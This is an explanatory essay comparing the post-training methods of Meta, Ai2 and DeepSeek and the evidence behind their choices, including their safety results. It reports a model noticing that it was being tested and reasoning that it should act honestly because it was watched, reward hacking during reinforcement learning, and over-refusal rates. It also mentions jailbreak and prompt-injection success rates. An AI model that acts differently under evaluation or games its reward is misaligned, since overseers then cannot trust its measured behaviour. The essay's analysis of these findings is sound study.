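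To isolate the effect of safety data, Meta trained six models with between 0% and 100% of its roughly 100,000 safety examples and kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed. Safety scores rose with more safety data and helpfulness scores stayed level, though both came from Meta's own reward models. Over-refusal also rose, reaching only about 0.05% on ordinary prompts but a much higher rate on 210 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. A lab could use these results to decide how much safety data to include, but they don't show whether PPO made the model any safer than rejection sampling alone.

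### Llama 3: DPO replaces PPO

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with four steps.

1. Train a reward model on all the human preference data collected so far.
2. Use rejection sampling to pick the best of 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, usually written by the best model of the previous round.
3. Fine-tune the pretrained model on these responses, together with synthetic data and a small amount of human-curated data.
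4. Run DPO on the newest preference pairs.

Llama 3's post-training used no online reinforcement learning, meaning on-policy training like PPO. Its reward model served only as a filter, as Lambert and Timbers point out in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. Repeating the post-training rounds made up for some of this. The newest preference pairs came from the best recent models, so DPO trained on responses fairly close to what the current model would write.

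Meta also had to modify DPO to make it stable. Special tokens that mark a conversation's format appear in both the preferred and the rejected response, so the loss pushed their probability up and down at once. The team suspected this was why some models repeated themselves or stopped abruptly, so it excluded those tokens from the loss. To counter DPO's displacement problem, it also added a term with a weight of 0.2 that raises the loss when the preferred response becomes less likely.

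"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" justifies choosing DPO over PPO in a single sentence. Meta's researchers had tried on-policy algorithms such as PPO, and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval, whose instructions a program can check. The paper reports no scores for the PPO models and no compute figures, and it doesn't say how large those models were or how carefully they were tuned.

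The compute claim is plausible. For Llama 2, each PPO step on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 steps took 18 to 37 hours. Generating text was about 20 times slower before the team found a workaround. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and DPO generates no text during training. But the saving was smaller than comparing the two algorithms alone would suggest, because Llama 3's recipe still generated 10 to 30 responses per prompt for rejection sampling.

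The performance claim is harder to assess. A poorly tuned PPO run would also have lost to DPO, and IFEval covers only one kind of task. Meta's results would have been useful to others, since academic researchers were already publishing controlled comparisons, such as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which appeared a month earlier. Meta may have had good internal evidence, but nobody outside the company can check it or tell whether it would apply to a different model.

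The safety evidence for Llama 3 is extensive but concerns the finished model. The team included adversarial prompts in both the SFT and DPO data, along with harmless prompts that resembled them. It tuned the proportions to balance how often the model broke safety rules against how often it refused legitimate requests. It found that the 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to be comparably safe. On internal benchmarks, the largest model broke the rules much less often than a competing open-source model but refused more legitimate requests. Meta did not name the competing models because outsiders could not reproduce the numbers.

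Other tests covered specific dangers. Attacks that hide instructions in text the model is processing succeeded 21.7% of the time against the largest Llama 3 model. In a study with 62 volunteers, access to the model did not significantly help people carry out simulated cyberattacks. None of the published tests compared a DPO model with a PPO model, so Meta gave no evidence on whether the switch affected safety.

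### Llama 4: back to online reinforcement learning

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the post that announced the models, describes a new order of stages: light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta chose this order because SFT and DPO "can over-constrain the model". A model trained to closely imitate one style of answer explores less during reinforcement learning, and Meta says this lowered accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics.

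The explanation makes sense because reinforcement learning relies on differences between good and bad responses. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, its attempts at a problem mostly all succeed or all fail, and there is little to learn from. Easy prompts cause the same problem. Meta used earlier Llama models to judge difficulty and removed more than half of its SFT data as too easy. For Behemoth, a teacher model with nearly two trillion parameters, it removed 95%. During reinforcement learning on Maverick, the larger of the two released models, Meta kept using the latest model to filter out easy prompts. A final round of DPO addressed remaining problems with response quality.

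Meta's reason for returning to online reinforcement learning is compatible with its reason for leaving PPO. In 2024 Meta said that DPO was better at following instructions, and in 2025 it said that too much DPO harmed reasoning. Reinforcement learning had also become more efficient. Meta rebuilt its training infrastructure for Behemoth and reports that training became about ten times more efficient than in previous generations. That would weaken the compute argument for DPO, although Meta doesn't make this connection.

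Meta says that choosing harder prompts for reinforcement learning produced a "step change in performance", but it doesn't give scores with and without the change or name the reinforcement learning algorithm. Comparing Llama 4 with Llama 3 can't isolate the effect of prompt selection, because Llama 4 also had a new architecture, more than twice as much pretraining data, and training from a much larger teacher model.

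The announcement contains less safety evidence than either earlier paper. It describes safeguards and GOAT, an automated red-teaming tool that simulates medium-skilled attackers over several turns of conversation, but it reports no rates of harmful responses. The safety section's only figures concern political bias. For example, refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2%. That may be an improvement for users, but it has little bearing on whether the new recipe changed how often the model gives dangerous responses.

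### The experimental model on LMArena

Meta's announcement included a striking score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, the public voting site run by LMArena. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, not the model people could download. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the version's head-to-head results, said it would add the public model to the leaderboard, and changed its policies.

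Surge AI, a data vendor with an interest in discrediting free public votes, gives an example of what this customisation produced. Asked "what time is it?", the experimental model responded with bullet points, bold text and emojis, and avoided answering the question. (Around the same time, a Meta executive denied a separate accusation, that the company had trained on test sets, as Fortune (2026) reports.)

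*The Leaderboard Illusion* then found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard before Llama 4's release, and 43 including the leaderboard for image tasks. The paper argues that publishing only the best score inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Some of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same site.

To test this, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

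LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes how much this matters. It argues that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise because their margins of error overlap. It also objects, correctly, that the researchers chose the spread of scores that produced the simulated 100-point gain from testing ten variants. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of about 65. Elsewhere, *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, which implies a standard deviation of about 27. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

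If the identical copies' margins of about ±20 points are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points. The best of 27 equally good variants would then score about 20 points too high on average before any new votes. That is enough to move a model several places, but far less than 100 points.

New votes remove the part of a score that comes from luck, but not a real advantage in pleasing voters, which LMArena regards as a sign of a better model. Willison objects that selecting the best of dozens of variants encourages labs to game the leaderboard and hides how the other variants did. In its reply to the critique, LMArena said that it publishes scores only for publicly released models, but the experimental Maverick had shown how that rule could fail.

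Customising a model for voters can raise its preference score without improving much else, which is the larger problem for a lab comparing recipes. In another experiment from the critique, researchers kept the fine-tuning budget fixed and raised the share of Chatbot Arena data from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark meant to predict Arena results, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to the live site. Even so, changing the data alone more than doubled the score. The 1417 score therefore doesn't support Meta's new order of stages, because it came from a different model and customisation for voters could explain much of it.

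### What Meta discloses about its 2026 models

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presents the first model in the family that followed Llama. Meta says its new approach to reinforcement learning gives "smooth, predictable gains". It reports that performance on the training problems rose steadily with more reinforcement learning, both on a single attempt and when the model needed only one success in 16 attempts. Meta takes this as a sign that the model became more reliable without losing variety in its reasoning. Accuracy also rose on problems outside the training data.

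These curves are better evidence than Meta gave for Llama 4 because they show that the method kept working as Meta scaled it up, but they don't compare it with any alternative. Meta did make such a comparison for pretraining, where it trained a series of small models and concluded that its new recipe needs less than a tenth of the compute to match Llama 4 Maverick. For post-training, Meta says that it rewards correct answers and penalises long reasoning, but it doesn't name the algorithm or any preference-learning method. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed.

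Meta has published more about safety. It tested Muse Spark for chemical, biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks before and after adding safety measures, and published a separate report on the results. It credits the model's refusals in dangerous domains to a combination of filtered pretraining data, safety-focused post-training and external guardrails, so the contribution of post-training is unclear. The evaluation group Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any other model the group had studied. The model often reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it. Meta found early signs that this awareness may change the model's behaviour on a small subset of alignment tests, but decided that this was not a reason to delay release.

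The model card for Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, an open-weight model from August, is more specific about method. It describes SFT on examples of safe behaviour, including tool use, followed by reinforcement learning that penalises policy violations and rewards helpful answers to legitimate requests. These two aims resemble those of Llama 2's reward models. But according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Glimmer is a smaller model that Meta distilled from Muse, so its card is not a reliable guide to how Meta trained the larger models.

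## Ai2 documents its choice between DPO, PPO and GRPO

Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, also chose DPO over PPO in 2024, but unlike Meta it published its measurements, including those for the methods it rejected. Ai2 is a nonprofit that releases the data, code and intermediate checkpoints behind its Tülu and Olmo models, so outsiders can check its reasoning. Lambert worked on both model families until 2026, so Lambert's explanations of them are well informed but not independent.

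### DPO's slow start

Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023, but most open models that summer stopped at SFT. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that it took people until about the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work. Zephyr, from Hugging Face, and Tülu 2, from Ai2, then made it popular. Both relied on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rates responses from many other models. Both also used an unusually low learning rate, $5\times10^{-7}$, so each update moved the model's weights only slightly.

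Early comparisons that used other settings could easily mislead. Lambert's December 2023 Interconnects post, *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, discusses an NVIDIA experiment in which PPO slightly beat DPO. NVIDIA's learning rate for DPO was $9\times10^{-6}$, 18 times the rate that had worked for Zephyr and Tülu 2. The Starling model's developers saw no significant improvement from DPO, but they had started from a model that had already had similar preference training.

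Lambert credited the success of Zephyr and Tülu 2 to their data and the search for good settings, not to the optimiser. He also asked whether UltraFeedback happened to suit DPO especially well. He concluded that settling the debate would require more direct comparisons that used shared code and reported their settings in detail.

### Comparing DPO and PPO on the same data

*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, published in June 2024 by researchers at Ai2 and the University of Washington, compares the two algorithms. The researchers started every run from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model and varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model, and the prompts that the model answers during PPO. They scored the results on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

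The researchers ran DPO on 14 preference datasets to compare them. The SFT model's average score was 56.8. After DPO, the average ranged from 51.5 with votes from Chatbot Arena to 61.0 with UltraFeedback, so some datasets made the model worse. The best data raised instruction following and truthfulness scores by more than 8 points each, while factual knowledge hardly changed with any dataset. The quality of the preference judgements mattered more than the quality of the responses being judged. When the researchers split UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that wrote the responses, the average was 57.3 for the strongest group and 57.5 for the weakest.

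Ai2 compared DPO and PPO by training with each on five of the datasets. Both methods used the same labelled comparisons, up to a limit of 60,908.

| Preference data | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
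| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO had the higher average score every time, leading by 0.7 points on average and 1.2 at most. Its lead in mathematics reached 2.5 points. On average, PPO did better in coding (by 2.9 points) and reasoning (1.3), but worse in truthfulness (2.5). The PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain part of their advantage there.

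The differences are small. The paper reports averages of 62.2 and 61.7 for the same PPO setup in two comparisons, a gap nearly as large as PPO's typical lead. A win on any single dataset could therefore be chance. PPO's wins on all five datasets are more convincing, since that would happen only about 3% of the time if the two methods were equally good. But a lab with a fixed budget would have gained much more from better data, which moved the average by up to 9.5 points.

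PPO's average lead of 2.3 points in safety comes almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena votes. Training on those votes seriously reduced safety under both methods, but less under PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety scores were 0.2 points lower on average. The researchers suspect that Chatbot Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic responses. A lab worried about safety would learn more from this experiment about which data to avoid than about which optimiser to use.

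A larger reward model helped less than the researchers expected. Increasing its size from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 53 to 58, but the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Unlike DPO, PPO can train on prompts for which nobody has collected responses. With the larger reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, PPO reached 62 on GSM8K, compared with 46 after SFT. Adding a wider mix of mathematics and coding prompts did not improve the overall average.

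When the researchers continued their best PPO run for three passes over the data, its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model judges the responses, kept rising. But its score peaked after half a pass on IFEval, which automatically checks whether responses follow instructions, and after one pass on GSM8K. A team that looked only at AlpacaEval 2 would therefore have trained for too long.

The paper recommends PPO with a large reward model and good synthetic data, although PPO takes much longer to train than DPO. On UltraFeedback, PPO took three days, plus about ten hours to train the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. Generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time. The researchers cut one PPO run from 60 hours to 12 by generating responses in larger batches, but the model then trained on slightly outdated responses and its average score fell by 0.6 points, which is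 most of PPO's usual lead over DPO.

### Why Tülu 3 used DPO anyway

Five months later, Ai2 released Tülu 3, which it trained from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Several of the same researchers worked on it, yet the team chose DPO for preference learning. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes two comparisons behind that choice. In the first, the team trained an early SFT model on UltraFeedback with four algorithms.

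| Algorithm | Settings tried | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | – | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference model but divides each response's change in log-probability by the number of tokens in the response, $|y|$:

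$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\Delta(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Delta(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)\right]$$

Ordinary DPO sums the changes in token log-probability over the whole response, so long responses carry more weight. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01, a 200-token response has a $\Delta$ of 2 and a 50-token response has a $\Delta$ of 0.5. Dividing $\Delta$ by the number of tokens gives 0.01 for both. This normalization should counteract the preference for long responses that human and AI judges share.

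Only length-normalised DPO improved on the SFT model. This does not contradict the June paper, because PPO's best score was still slightly above ordinary DPO's, and the June paper had not compared PPO with length-normalised DPO. But the team tried six settings of length-normalised DPO and only two of PPO. Training for one pass instead of three, with everything else unchanged, raised length-normalised DPO's score from 53.4 to 57.3, so testing more settings might have changed the ranking.

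The second comparison, later in development, was fairer. The team trained a reward model on the same preference data it used for DPO, ran PPO on the same prompts, and tried several settings. PPO scored slightly below DPO on average. Lambert and colleagues note that they trained the reward model only once and did not tune it, so PPO might have done better with more work. PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes (groups of GPUs) and DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much compute.

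The team decided that DPO used compute more efficiently. The measurements support that decision, but they don't show that DPO is the better algorithm. DPO performed about as well as PPO with a fourteenth of the compute, and the team didn't have enough compute to tune PPO thoroughly. The savings mattered because the team wanted to run many experiments on data, which the June paper had found to be more important than the algorithm.

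In those experiments, adding new prompts improved the results, while adding more response pairs for the same prompts did not. Including responses from the Tülu 3 SFT model also helped, and brought DPO's data closer to on-policy. The choice of AI judge made little difference, with averages between 56.6 and 57.3 across five judges. The final datasets held 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion one. Compared with UltraFeedback, they raised the average by 1.8 and 3.3 points respectively. Both gains are larger than PPO's gain over DPO in any of the June comparisons.

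### Verifiable rewards and the move to GRPO

Lambert and colleagues used PPO for Tülu 3 in a stage after DPO, with verifiable rewards. A response earned 10 points if a program confirmed that it was correct, and zero otherwise. About half of the roughly 30,000 prompts were math problems, and the rest were instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs.

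This use of PPO avoided the need for a good reward model, which had been the main difficulty in the earlier comparison. Adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward made the results noisier. The reward model was useful only for initializing PPO's value model.

The gains were modest and mostly on the benchmarks the team had targeted. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K, from 42.0 to 43.7 on the competition problems in MATH, and from 81.1 to 82.4 on IFEval. Its overall average rose by only 0.4 points, and the 70-billion model's average did not change. The 405-billion model, the largest, gained 7.4 points on MATH. For the 8-billion model, the stage took 65 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 10 hours for DPO.

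Some of these gains may not carry over to other tasks. The training prompts came from the GSM8K and MATH training sets and used the same types of constraint as IFEval. Ai2 also picked the final 8-billion-parameter checkpoint by its MATH and IFEval scores. It had set aside a second group of benchmarks and did not look at their scores during development. The verifiable-rewards stage raised the score on a mathematics test in this group from 33.0 to 35.4, but raised the score on instructions with new kinds of constraint only from 23.9 to 24.3.

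The new constraints may be harder, but the gap between 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on the new test is very wide, and Meta's Llama 3.1 models show a similar gap. Lambert and colleagues conclude that models generally overfit to IFEval's particular constraints. This also weakens the case for Llama 3's method, because IFEval was the benchmark Meta named when it said DPO performed better than PPO.

PPO's value model was a burden at large sizes, so for the 405-billion-parameter model the team saved compute by using a value model of only 8 billion parameters. The team also suggested trying GRPO later, since it needs no value model. In early 2025 Ai2 followed up with Tülu 3.1, an update of the 8-billion-parameter model that used GRPO instead of PPO in the last stage and left the earlier stages unchanged. Changing one stage allows a cleaner comparison than most releases do, but Ai2 also retuned the settings,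 so it's unclear how much GRPO itself contributed to the new model's higher scores.

### How safety changed from stage to stage

Ai2 measured Tülu 3's safety with six benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around safety training). Two also test whether it answers harmless requests that look dangerous. Lambert and colleagues published the scores for every training stage.

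| Model | Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 8B | Overall average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 70B | Safety | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 70B | Overall average | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 405B | Safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| 405B | Overall average | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

DPO lowered safety at every model size. The largest drop was on Do-Anything-Now, which combines harmful requests with well-known jailbreaks. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 88.3 on it after SFT, 69.7 after DPO and 62.0 at the end of training. Because every prompt in that test is harmful, the drop can't be due to the model refusing fewer safe requests. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that resemble them, the same model improved from 90.4 to 93.3.

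How Ai2 made its preference data may explain part of the decline. The DPO prompts included many harmful requests, but the judge, GPT-4o, rated each response on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, none of which directly rewards a refusal. The verifiable rewards covered only mathematics and checkable instructions, so they did not reinforce refusals either.

Ai2's way of choosing methods made a decline in safety easy to accept, because safety was only one of the 12 scores in the overall average. At the smallest model size, DPO's loss of 5.9 points in safety lowered the average by about 0.5, while its gain of 21 points on AlpacaEval 2 raised it by about 1.8. The published comparisons between DPO and PPO for Tülu 3 give only the averages, so they don't show whether PPO would have preserved more of the safety training. None of the benchmarks Ai2 had set aside measured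 safety.

At the two smaller sizes, the final models were still safer on these tests than Meta's versions of Llama 3.1, which scored 75.2 at 8 billion parameters and 76.5 at 70 billion. At 405 billion, Meta's version scored 86.8, about the same as Ai2's. To test whether safety training harms other skills, Ai2 also left the safety examples out of the SFT data. The average on five other benchmarks was 63.7 without them and 64.1 with them, so there was no sign of a trade-off at that stage.

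### Why Olmo 3 kept DPO

Ai2 next applied the Tülu 3 recipe to its own base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 used the same three stages and extended the last one. By the time Ai2 released Olmo 3 in late 2025, DeepSeek's R1 had led many labs to organise post-training around large-scale reinforcement learning. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) kept SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning for both main versions of the model: Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly.

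The team changed the preference data based on delta learning, the idea that the gap in quality between two responses matters more than how good either one is. They took the preferred response from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model. Lambert's example is a pair from Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The preference label comes from the difference in model size instead of a judge's verdict. SFT can only teach a model to copy the better response, whereas DPO can also teach it which differences make a response better.

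Ettinger and colleagues say they used these pairs in Think because the pairs improved reasoning beyond what SFT alone could achieve and prepared the model for reinforcement learning. For Instruct, the team also used DPO to encourage shorter answers and improve multi-turn conversations. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Think model trained on about 200,000 pairs and the Instruct model of the same size on 260,000. Both then went through reinforcement learning with a version of GRPO that has no KL penalty.

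Think's scores rose at each stage, but that doesn't prove that DPO was necessary, since reinforcement learning might have produced the same gains without it. Tülu 3 tested this more directly by running the verifiable-rewards stage on GSM8K from both an SFT model and a DPO model. Both reached the same reward in training, but the SFT model had to move further from its starting point. Starting from the stronger model usually gave better test results. This supports using DPO first, though only for one kind of task and with far less reinforcement learning than R1 received.

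Outsiders can investigate the question further because Ai2 released Olmo 3 checkpoints saved after each stage, along with versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. *Represented but misread* (2026), for example, used both sets of models to follow how post-training changes a model step by step.

Olmo 3's headline results compare the largest Think model with its rivals in mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge and chat, but not in safety. In their overview of the recipe, Ettinger and colleagues also give reasons for DPO that concern capability and style, not safety.

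Training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, including about nine days of post-training. The team ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings, which makes a method that runs quickly appealing.

### Why leading labs dropped DPO

DPO mostly disappeared from the leading published recipes after R1. Labs still used preferences, but as part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Lambert and Timbers, who both worked on Olmo 3, discussed the reasons on Interconnects in June 2026.

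Lambert hypothesizes that DPO is most useful for cleaning up after SFT on other models' outputs. Most of Olmo 3's SFT examples came from Qwen and DeepSeek models, whose responses are quite unlike what Olmo's base model would write. If he is right, imitating those responses leaves flaws that DPO can correct, and labs that generate SFT data with their own models have fewer flaws to correct. The leading labs could then be right to drop DPO and Ai2 right to keep it. Researchers could test whether DPO improves a model more after SFT on another lab's outputs than after SFT on its own, but neither Lambert nor Timbers cites such an experiment.

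Resources are also part of Lambert's explanation. He argues that large labs have the resources to engineer methods with higher peak performance, while DPO is a good way to get a solid model but not the best one. Other developers still used DPO or a close relative in 2025, and Lambert lists SmolLM 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 as examples.

Timbers is less sure that the labs had good evidence, and suspects that some of these changes owe more to fashion than to rigorous ablations (experiments that remove or replace one part of a recipe at a time). Timbers cites Nemotron 3 Super, for which NVIDIA kept a traditional RLHF stage after most other labs had abandoned it, and reported large gains. This example involves RLHF with a reward model, so it provides little evidence about DPO itself, but it suggests that a method can go out of use while it still works.

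Lambert also argues that a team's organisation limits which recipe it can use. The Tülu 3 team wanted to beat Llama 3's results but could not expand to run a process as complicated as Meta's, so it settled on three clear stages. Olmo 3 stretched Ai2's capacity further. The team added reasoning to its existing recipe instead of rebuilding it around reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek had done. Lambert thinks this was easier and left less room for improvement, but doubts that DeepSeek's approach would have helped models as small as Olmo. Papers rarely mention such constraints, so another lab could easily assume that a recipe chosen to suit a small team was chosen for its technical merit.

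## DeepSeek drops the value model and learned rewards for reasoning

The Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced GRPO, the method Ai2 adopted for Tülu 3.1, in February 2024 as an alternative to PPO that uses fewer computing resources. DeepSeek used GRPO again for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, and stopped using learned reward models to score reasoning. A lab can make either change without the other. DeepSeek first used GRPO with a learned reward model, and Ai2 used PPO with verifiable rewards.

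### What the value model costs

PPO adjusts each token's probability according to its *advantage*, which is the difference between the result and the value model's estimate. The value model is usually about as large as the model in training, and the lab has to train it too. By a common rule of thumb, a model in training takes about 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter, while a frozen one takes 2. A value model with 7 billion parameters would add about 112 gigabytes, compared with 14 for a frozen reference model of the same size.

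The value model is also hard to train because it has to predict the reward at every token, but usually only the last token receives a reward (*DeepSeekMath*, 2024). Long responses make this harder, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A reasoning model often goes back and corrects itself, so a mistake halfway through is a poor guide to whether the final answer will be right.

In GRPO, the advantage of response $i$ is its reward $r_i$ compared with the rewards of all the responses to the same prompt:

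$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{d}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of those rewards and $d$ is their standard deviation.

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only the first response were correct, its advantage would be about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all four were correct or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

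GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a correct step in a failed solution becomes less likely along with the mistake that ruined it. An accurate value model could give the two different advantages, so dropping the value model makes sense only if it was not very accurate.

### The evidence for GRPO over PPO

For "DeepSeekMath", DeepSeek applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT. It used about 144,000 questions and 64 responses to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, and from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark that the training questions did not target. The model gave the right answer more consistently, but was no more likely to find it at least once in many attempts. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already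 produce.

These gains show that reinforcement learning helped, but not that GRPO was better than PPO, because *DeepSeekMath* reports no PPO run. The paper's argument against PPO is that a value model needs memory and compute, but it doesn't report how much GRPO saves. DeepSeek did compare GRPO with two forms of rejection sampling, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Sampling from the latest model beat sampling from the original SFT model, and GRPO beat both. DeepSeek attributed GRPO's lead to penalising bad responses and varying the size of each correction.

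DeepSeek later published a direct comparison of PPO and GRPO. The expanded *DeepSeek-R1* describes the experiment, and the supplement to the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), has a section on the two algorithms. DeepSeek trained a 16-billion-parameter model with each algorithm and tested it on MATH. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a setting called $\lambda$ at its default of 0.95, but came close with $\lambda$ at 1.0.

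The setting $\lambda$ controls how much PPO relies on the value model. When $\lambda$ is 1, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value model's estimate at that point. At lower values, the final reward counts for less the further away it is. With $\lambda$ at 0.95 and no other discounting, the reward's weight 100 tokens before the end is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, so the advantage depends almost entirely on the value model's estimates. PPO therefore did better when it relied less on the value model, which supports DeepSeek's view that the value model was the weak part.

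DeepSeek concluded that a well-tuned PPO can match GRPO but needs more tuning and more compute. This is a sound reason to switch, though it doesn't show that GRPO produces a better final model. The experiment covered one fairly small model and one benchmark. It did not vary response length, so it did not test whether value models fail on long responses.

### Why R1 used rules to score reasoning

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning and no SFT. A program gave one reward for a correct answer or passing code, and another for putting the reasoning between the required tags. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

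DeepSeek used a learned reward model for mathematics in 2024. It says it dropped learned reward models for reasoning because they are open to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes compute and complicates the process.

The published evidence of hacking comes from a reward model for helpfulness. It shows that the reward can rise while reasoning gets worse: as training went on, the reward increased, but the language model's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. But DeepSeek had trained that reward model on non-reasoning questions, so it's not surprising that it was a poor guide to programming. A reward model trained to recognise correct solutions might have been more reliable, but *DeepSeek-R1* does not report a comparison with one.

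The decision was still reasonable. When a program can check the answer, a learned model adds little and can introduce errors. The main drawback is that rule-based rewards limit what a lab can train on. For example, DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness is hard to determine.

DeepSeek kept learned judgements where it had no reliable rule. For the final R1, it trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by DeepSeek-V3, and another for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It used these reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek-V3 also judged some of the reasoning examples for supervised fine-tuning by comparing them with known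 answers.

In that second stage, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, while its mathematics scores rose slightly. A short period of preference training therefore did no visible harm to reasoning. The size of the gain is less certain, because both benchmarks use an AI judge and DeepSeek had labelled its helpfulness data with ArenaHard's prompt format, which made the reward similar to the test.

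MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had similar trouble with learned rewards but handled it differently. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that its reward models preferred longer responses even when the reasoning was no better. Varied training data and adversarial examples often failed to keep this bias from affecting the model. MiniMax therefore watched for unexplained growth in response length during reinforcement learning and recalibrated the reward model when it appeared. Like DeepSeek, it began with rule-based rewards and added learned ones later. The paper gives no figures for how well the monitoring worked, but MiniMax's experience suggests that testing a reward model before training is not enough.

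### What R1's safety evaluation found

DeepSeek tested R1 on six public benchmarks for safety and on 1,120 questions of its own, half in Chinese and half in English. It tested its models alone and with a "risk control system", in which a keyword filter flags conversations and DeepSeek-V3 decides whether to withdraw the response. The other companies' scores include whatever safeguards they had.

| System | Public benchmarks, average safety score | HarmBench safety score | Unsafe responses, DeepSeek's questions | Refusals, DeepSeek's questions |
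|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 85.9 | 35.0 | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| R1 with risk control | 95.0 | 89.3 | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.5 | 67.0 | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 96.3 | 96.0 | 5.3% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o | 92.2 | 72.7 | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.6 | 83.3 | 10.7% | 3.6% |

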